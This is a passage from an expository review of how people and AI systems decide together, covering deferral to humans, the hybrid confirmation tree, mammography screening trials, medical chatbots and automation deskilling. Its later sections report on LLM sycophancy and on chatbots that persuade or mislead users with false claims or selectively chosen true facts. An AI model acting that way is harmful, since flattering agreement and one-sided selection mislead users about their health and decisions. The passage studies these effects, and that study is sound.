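4. The system applies these cut-offs to new photographs.

On the past photographs, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the classifier 97.2%. A perfect rejector, which always picked whichever of the two was right, would have reached 99.4%. Bondi and colleagues chose to defer only 1% of photographs, and still expected higher accuracy than the volunteers or the classifier achieved alone.

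In deferral, the rejector does the discrimination instead of the person. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the radiologist who ignored the blur got 75 right with the AI's advice. If a rejector sent her the blurred scans and left the clear ones to the AI, she and the AI would together get 86 right, as many as the ideal decision-maker, even if she never learned when to trust the AI.

When cases are divided this way, nobody checks the ones the machine decides alone. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* illustrates the risk. An AI gave each of 13,896 mammograms a score from 1 to 10, in a sample that deliberately included many cancers. If a clinic had cleared every mammogram scoring 5 or less without a radiologist reading it, radiologists would have avoided reading 58% of the mammograms without cancer, but 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found would have been missed.

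### Learning when to defer

A rejector can use much more than a single score. A common method trains the classifier first, estimates how likely the classifier and the person are to be wrong on each case, and gives the case to whichever is less likely to err. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, instead train the classifier and the rejector together to minimise the errors of the whole system:

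system error = Pr(machine keeps the case and is wrong) + Pr(machine defers and the person is wrong)

Training the classifier together with the rule that defers cases to people lets the classifier specialise in cases that people find hard. It may then be inaccurate on the cases it defers, so its predictions would be a poor second opinion on those.

Finding the best pair of classifier and rejector is computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues consider the simplest kind, which add up weighted features of a case and compare the total with a cut-off. They prove that even when some pair of this kind makes no errors, no efficient method can guarantee to find a pair with an error rate appreciably below 50%, the rate expected from coin-tossing on yes-or-no questions. The proof assumes that two classes of computing problem, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral,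 standard methods quickly find a perfect classifier of this kind if one exists.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method can still work in most cases. Mozannar and colleagues offer an exact method that finds the best pair for the training data but is too slow for large data sets. They also offer a faster, approximate method. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, the approximate one 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%.

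Data may be a bigger obstacle in practice. Every training case needs both a person's answer and the correct answer, and a hospital would have to collect new answers if its staff changed. The person may also have information that the rejector is not given, so the rejector has to estimate when that information will help.

### What people do with a deferred case

Most tests of deferral are simulations that combine the machine's answers with answers people gave earlier. They assume that people decide a deferred case exactly as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with severe breathing trouble described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any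 combination of these or none. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, the system hid the predictions likely to do harm and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would hide the prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
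| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. A simulation would have used an accuracy of 62% for these decisions, but the clinicians' accuracy was 55%. That difference was not significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Some clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

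The test favoured deferral in one respect, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose what to hide. Their system therefore caught every wrong prediction, which a real rejector could not do.

Bondi and colleagues had more encouraging results. People judged deferred photographs more accurately when they saw a message saying that the AI had deferred, and less accurately when they saw its prediction. The researchers had picked photographs on which the AI was wrong half the time, so its predictions were bound to be of little use. People also had only one question to answer about each photograph, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and not others, which may have drawn their attention to the conditions with predictions.

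### Two people and an AI

Another way to avoid the problem is never to show anyone the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare ordinary advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

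At least one person therefore supports every final answer. The people don't have to judge whether the AI is right, but they do have to be good at the task.

Suppose each person is right with probability p = 0.7, the AI is right with probability q = 0.8, and all their errors are independent. The tree can reach a right answer in three ways:

| | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | p × q | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560 |
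| First person right, AI wrong, second person right | p × (1 − q) × p | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| First person wrong, AI right, second person right | (1 − p) × q × p | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| Total | | 0.826 |

The tree therefore achieves synergy. It needs a second person in 38% of cases, or 1.38 people per case on average. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only to break a tie, would score 0.784 and need 2.42 people per case.

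The tree's advantage over the AI disappears as the AI improves. When each person is right 70% of the time, the formula simplifies to 0.49 + 0.42q, which is greater than the AI's accuracy, q, only while q is below about 84%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree is right only 88.9% of the time, because the two people are wrong more often than right when they overrule the AI.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on 10 published data sets, with more than 41,000 judgements about skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, online reviews, news headlines and rearrests. They simulated its use by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice and working out what the tree would have decided. The tree beat advice in all 10 data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It clearly lost three, all on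 hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people who received its answer as advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with advice rejected it 80% of the time, and tiebreakers only 47%. Applied to 1,000 cases, these averages give:

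| Disagreements | Right answers with advice | Right answers with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 210 where the AI was right | 71 | 149 |
| 130 where the AI was wrong | 104 | 61 |
| All 340 | 175 | 210 |

The tree was more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. Someone who followed the AI in all 340 disagreements would also have got 210 right, so on average people with advice could have gained about as much by deferring to the AI more often. Tiebreakers did badly when the AI was wrong, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. A hospital that keeps radiologists mainly to catch the AI's errors would therefore have reason to prefer advice, unless the tree's extra right answers on other cases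 mattered more.

A companion paper confirms that related errors remove most of the possible gain over the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the tree with a vote among three people on six data sets. The tree was 2 to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. The tree therefore mainly suits organisations that are not allowed, or not willing, to let the AI decide by itself.

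Such an organisation can also adjust the tree to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. If it sets the AI to report cancer on the slightest suspicion, one radiologist's "yes" is enough for a positive result. If it sets the AI to report cancer almost never, both radiologists have to say "yes". Settings in between give intermediate rates of misses and false alarms.

The tree costs more than advice because it sometimes needs a second opinion. In Berger and colleagues' comparison with advice, it needed one for 22% of book reviews and 49% of hotel reviews, while expert endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) needed one in 20% of cases. The tree's 4.45 points therefore come partly from extra human work. It would be fairer to spend the same money on second opinions for people with advice, but Berger and colleagues did not test this. People asked to settle a real disagreement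 might also behave differently from the people in the data, who did not know that anyone had disagreed.

How well the tree performs depends heavily on who breaks the tie. When the computer paired the weakest third of people with tiebreakers from the strongest third, the tree beat advice by 17 points. With tiebreakers from the weakest third, it did slightly worse than advice. A clinic could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and call on a senior one only when a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

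### Two generations of mammography aid

Breast screening allows a far larger comparison between an aid that advised on every image and one that also divided the work. The older aid, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs a closer look. American regulators approved CAD in 1998, and it spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

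Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 examinations read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

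In early laboratory tests, CAD programs marked a large share of the cancers on selected mammograms, but in a clinic nearly all their marks are false. Lehman and colleagues calculate that CAD would at best reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick out that one mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

Among the 107 radiologists who used CAD for only some examinations, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. They may have paid less attention to unmarked areas when using CAD, much as the radiologists in the mammography experiment searched less when the AI had missed a cancer. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, and clinics may have used CAD on the harder ones. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

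Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, sometimes followed by a meeting to settle disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that this means reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, when radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading without AI or to screening with AI. In the AI group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, as CAD does.

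*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the trial's main result, which covers 105,934 women. The result concerns interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found and for workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarises the trial's earlier results.

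| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is below 1.20, so the trial met its aim. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

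The gain in sensitivity was significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening (1.4 more per 1,000 women) rather than from fewer interval cancers (0.2 fewer). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been detected before the next round of screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The position paper takes the hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but only longer follow-up can show whether that view is right.

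### A better algorithm or a better division of work?

Comparing CAD with MASAI cannot establish that CAD failed because it advised on every image and that MASAI succeeded because it divided the work. MASAI also used a much newer algorithm, took place in another country, used double reading as the control, and assigned participants at random instead of relying on clinic records. Its AI both sorted the mammograms and marked them, so the trial cannot separate the effects of triage and advice.

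Giving every mammogram one reader instead of two would halve the number of readings, so a 44% fall in workload is roughly what triage would produce if about one mammogram in eight still had two readers. The extra cancers are harder to explain, because taking away a second reader should not by itself help anyone find more of them. The gain probably came from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at mammograms they knew had scored 10.

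Two further results suggest that the algorithm itself matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one, on mammograms from Norway. The older version gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, and the newer version gave 93.5% of them that score. Under the same triage rule, an update alone would send more cancers to two readers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a laboratory experiment in which radiologists used a modern AI purely as an aid. Their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time, though CAD had also looked good in the laboratory.

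Other screening projects keep the AI's judgement separate from the radiologists'. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader in the British programme with Google's AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the team ran the AI at 12 live sites, without letting it affect care, the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the AI's cut-offs. Any arrangement that relies on a fixed score, including deferral and MASAI's triage, could have the same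 problem.

To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the division of work, a trial would have to give every group the same AI. One group of radiologists could see its marks on every mammogram and keep double reading, another could have triage without marks, and a third could have both. Berger and colleagues held the AI constant when they compared the tree to advice, and found that the arrangement made a difference of several points. But their evidence comes from recorded judgements on other tasks, so it cannot show how much of MASAI's result was due to triage.

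## Advice given in conversation

An AI that scores mammograms receives the whole image and returns a number from 1 to 10, whereas a chatbot receives only what its user thinks to type. The chatbot's answer can take any form and may change when the user adds a detail or objects. In most of the experiments described so far, the AI had the complete case, gave one answer from a short list, and did not change its advice however people reacted. This let researchers count right and wrong advice, but it also meant the experiments could not show several ways a conversation can fail.

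### Symptoms in, diagnoses out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when ordinary people ask an LLM about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

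| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's suggestions in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People with an LLM chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the LLM users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

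On average, the share fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. Users and models both contributed to the first drop. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

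The second loss, between what the models suggested and what participants listed, was larger. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed only 1.33, so they probably left out some correct ones, and 38.7% of those they listed were correct, barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Their choices of action, such as whether to call an ambulance, were also no better than the control group's, so the problem went beyond forgetting to list conditions.

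Developers can test a chatbot cheaply by having another LLM play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

### Letting the model ask the questions

The trial ran between August and October 2024, so its models are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that helps little if users leave out the facts that matter. Doctors deal with this problem by interviewing the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients from the referral letter and the patient's own account, and matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them.

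In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM can conduct such an interview. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described real symptoms to one of five versions of Google's Gemini, assigned at random. One version let the user lead. The other four asked follow-up questions, either from a doctor's standard list or chosen by the model. For 517 users who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, clinicians judged whether the AI's top five suggestions included it. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The model's own questions worked about as well as the standard list (72% and 78% accuracy, not a significant difference).

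Interviewing therefore reduces the first loss. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not what users concluded from it, so the second loss could be as large as before.

Tests of a newer product have the same gap. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that Mount Sinai researchers found that the product missed some of the most urgent referrals. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context, not to give a single response to a scenario. The objection is fair, but participants in Bean and colleagues' trial could exchange as many messages as they liked and still did much worse than the models had done from a single prompt.

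### A poor assistant that still helped

Conversation has worked better in forecasting. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of 2023, such as a share index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed one group's model to reason like an exceptionally accurate forecaster, and the other's to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

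The poor assistant's own forecasts were worse than the good one's on all six questions. Its figure for migrants, for example, was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Yet both assistants seemed to help about equally:

| Forecasting error (lower is better) | Control | Good assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
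| Median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The bitcoin question asked about the computing power of the bitcoin network, but some people seem to have answered with the price of a bitcoin. Excluding the question, which Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to do, puts the good assistant ahead, with errors 41% smaller than the control group's, compared with 29% smaller for the poor one.

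Measured by median error, the poor assistant's users did worse than the control group. A likely explanation is that any assistant that offers numbers keeps people from being wildly wrong, which greatly reduces the average error, but a biased one also pulls ordinary guesses away from the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that the conversation itself made people think harder. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because no group received the numbers without a conversation.

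Forecasting also avoids both losses in the medical trial. The written question contains everything the chatbot needs to know about the task, and the user only has to take one number from the reply.

### Informing and persuading

A chatbot's instructions can lead it to inform people, by reporting whatever bears on their decision, or to persuade them, by reporting whatever will bring them to a conclusion someone else has chosen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong such persuasion can be in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. LLMs and people argued for British policies in text chats with strangers, who rated their agreement with the policies before and after. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the LLMs raised agreement by about 13 points out of 100, elite debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. In a separate test with real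 money, an LLM raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers did.

The LLMs' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the LLMs did no better than coached debaters. Argyle and colleagues (2025) similarly found that interactive conversation was little more persuasive than one generic message. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports other experiments in which chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

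In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effects also depend on people taking part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

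Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Campaigns face the same obstacle. One firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and started about 35,000 conversations (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

This is less reassuring about advice, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation has already chosen the subject and wants an answer. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison. Even then, people may not act on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither adviser changed how much they gave.

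### True facts, chosen for effect

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot can badly mislead people using only true facts, even though this seems to count as persuasion.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether an operation would help her knee. Of ten equally good studies, four favour the operation and six do not. She starts out thinking the operation is as likely to help as not. Each study is twice as likely to be right as wrong, whether or not the operation works.

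| Studies the chatbot mentions | Odds that the operation works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The four favourable ones | 2⁴ = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| All ten | 2⁴ ÷ 2⁶ = 1 to 4 | 20% |

She can look up each of the four studies and find that the chatbot described it accurately. Her reasoning is also sound, provided the four are a fair sample. But she cannot see how the chatbot chose them, so checking each fact will not reveal the problem. If she believes the chatbot is neutral, it has deceived her without saying anything false. A better test is to show her the other six studies. If her view changes sharply, the first answer did not inform her.

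Every short answer leaves things out, so an answer isn't misleading just because it is selective. "Four studies favour it and six do not" is shorter than four study summaries and gives the person asking an accurate impression of the evidence.

A warning can help if it shows people that the information was selected to favour one side. According to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, AI-written arguments shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by nearly 10 points on average, and attributing the arguments to an AI, a human expert or nobody made no meaningful difference. In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a label also had little effect, but telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them weakened its influence on all 60 policy issues. People can allow for what is missing if they know they are hearing one side, which they can't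 learn from a label that only says an AI wrote the text.

### When the adviser agrees too easily

Sycophancy is the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. It makes the model's agreement less informative. Suppose a person is right on 70% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a chatbot on 80%, with unrelated errors. The person states an answer first, and the chatbot either judges independently or agrees automatically some of the time:

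| | Never agrees automatically | Agrees automatically half the time | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the two agree | 620 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Person right when they agree | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| Person's errors that the chatbot contradicts | 240 | 120 | 0 |
| Right answers if the person always follows the chatbot | 800 | 750 | 700 |

A user who takes the chatbot for an independent judge will be 90% sure whenever it agrees. That is too confident in the last two columns, and the user also loses half or all of the corrections. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI did tend to repeat the diagnoses of doctors who had answered first.

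Agreement from an AI may not always make people more confident. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that the AI could increase it. This is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because arguing for a political opinion on instruction is different from approving of someone's private plan. Even if a sycophantic chatbot leaves its users' confidence unchanged, they still don't get corrected when they are wrong.

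### Designing the conversation

General warnings do not solve these problems. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and Liao, 2026) found that structured information about the risks of health chatbots reduced trust in them but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. Changes to the conversation itself look more promising.

Before giving advice, a chatbot may need to ask for missing facts. If a man with a chest infection asks about antibiotics and doesn't mention his penicillin allergy, the chatbot can learn of it only by asking. Breda and colleagues' results support asking before answering. Each question takes the user's time, so the most useful ones are those whose answers could change the advice. Here, that includes asking about allergies but probably not about his job.

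Stating alternatives guards against one-sided selection, but a list alone is not enough. The models in the medical trial offered about two conditions per conversation, and people chose badly among them. The chatbot should also explain how to tell the alternatives apart and which is urgent. For a headache, it might say that stress is a common cause, but that the user should call an ambulance if the pain became severe within seconds. Letting the model answer before the user shares their own theory would also limit sycophancy.

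Finally, the chatbot can check understanding by asking users to describe in their own words what they will do and what would make them seek help sooner. If a user has disregarded the most dangerous possibility, the chatbot may be able to detect this from the reply. The question should test whether users understand the advice, without pressing them to agree with it. A trial of this step would have to score users' final decisions, because a patient may wrongly stay at home even when the transcript contains the right diagnosis.

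## Learning from the aid and losing skill to it

Most of the experiments described so far took a single session, which is too short to show how an aid changes the people who use it. Over months of use, a doctor may learn which advice to ignore, but she may also get worse at working without the aid.

### The ironies of automation

The classic argument that automation erodes skill comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants. Her argument rests on three premises:

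1. Skills fade without practice.
2. Automation does the routine work, so operators get less practice.
3. Operators still have to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine work.

Operators of automated systems get little practice at manual control, yet they need the most skill when they have to take over. The problem may take a generation to appear, because the first operators of an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills, while their successors never acquire them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

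These premises fit deferral better than decision support. If an aid advises on every case, the person still sees every case, and loses practice only to the extent that the advice replaces her own thinking. If an AI instead decides all the clear scans and defers the hard ones to a trainee radiologist, she practises only on those and may never learn what an ordinary scan looks like.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

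In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Colonoscopy is a test of Bainbridge's first two premises but not the third, because the procedures doctors do without the AI are no harder than the ones they do with it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random according to the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

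In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study found no significant change between the first and last phases.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
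| Procedures | 1,443 without AI | 5,013, of which 3,274 without AI |
| When researchers measured unaided work again | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before and after | 28.4% → 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% → 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% → 36.3% |

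Dates were chosen at random only after the AI arrived, so the random choice does not rule out other differences between the two periods in the Polish comparison. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall. But they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

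The fall was also very uneven between female and male doctors. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Doctors with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, even if nothing has changed, although they also have more skill to lose.

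In the Polish procedures with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI helped that much in Poland, either the doctors must have lost a great deal of skill or the later patients must have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because using AI on some days made doctors worse on the days without it. Their data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

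Other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports as an objection to the claim that doctors really lost skill. This objection is weaker than it seems. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was close to significant. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, but they found only about six per 100 procedures, so a modest decline would be hard to detect.

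The fall, if real, may have come from a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, which would be closer to complacency than to the decay of skill that Bainbridge described. Such a habit could form within weeks. The Polish doctors had little time to forget their skills, since they averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half their procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

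The Norwegian study does not show that doctors are safe from either problem. Its experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it (26.7% compared with 28.3%). They may have paid it little attention, in which case they could not have come to depend on it. The confidence interval for the change in their later unaided work runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible.

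The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI, detecting polyps in 39.5% of procedures with it. Their unaided rate afterwards was 36.3%, but no lasting gain remains after the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the later procedures. Some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest both results may be right, because doctors could rely on an AI while they have it and recover once it is gone. Hospitals that buy an AI normally keep it, so the Polish arrangement is closer to what would happen if the system suddenly failed.

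### The missing comparison

Both studies compare doctors with their own earlier performance. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a different standard:

skilling effect, λ = quality of unaided decisions after using AI − quality the same people would have reached by then without ever using AI

A negative λ means deskilling. Suppose a trainee detects polyps in 30% of colonoscopies, uses an AI for a year and then detects them in 34% without it. If a year of unaided practice would have raised her rate to 38%, λ is −4 points, even though a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 4. This matters for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, whose last phase came on average 17 months after their first. Ordinary practice should have improved their work in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

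Estimating λ requires a similar group that never had the AI, which some experiments on simpler tasks include. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had an AI and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had one. The researchers assigned people at random, so the AI caused the difference. But failing to practise arithmetic during an experiment is very different from losing a skill built up over decades.

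How people use the AI seems to matter more than how often they use it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but their later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning they still did themselves than on the number of requests. People who found the puzzles hard may also have asked for more help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to think about what they were handing over to an LLM. They handed over less, and later scored about as well without the LLM as people who had never used it, so the feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill but not improved it.

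### Does feedback teach people when to follow an aid?

Even a doctor who keeps her own skill has to learn when the aid is wrong. Outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after they decide, is an obvious way to teach this. Berger and colleagues, in the August 2026 version of their re-analysis of the 2024 meta-analysis on synergy, found that only 10 of its 74 papers included any. They then compared synergy with and without feedback:

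| Conditions | Results | Average synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues propose that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. A person who sees the highlighted words in a review and then learns the correct answer can work out which highlights to distrust. If people never learn the answer, the highlights may persuade them without teaching them this.

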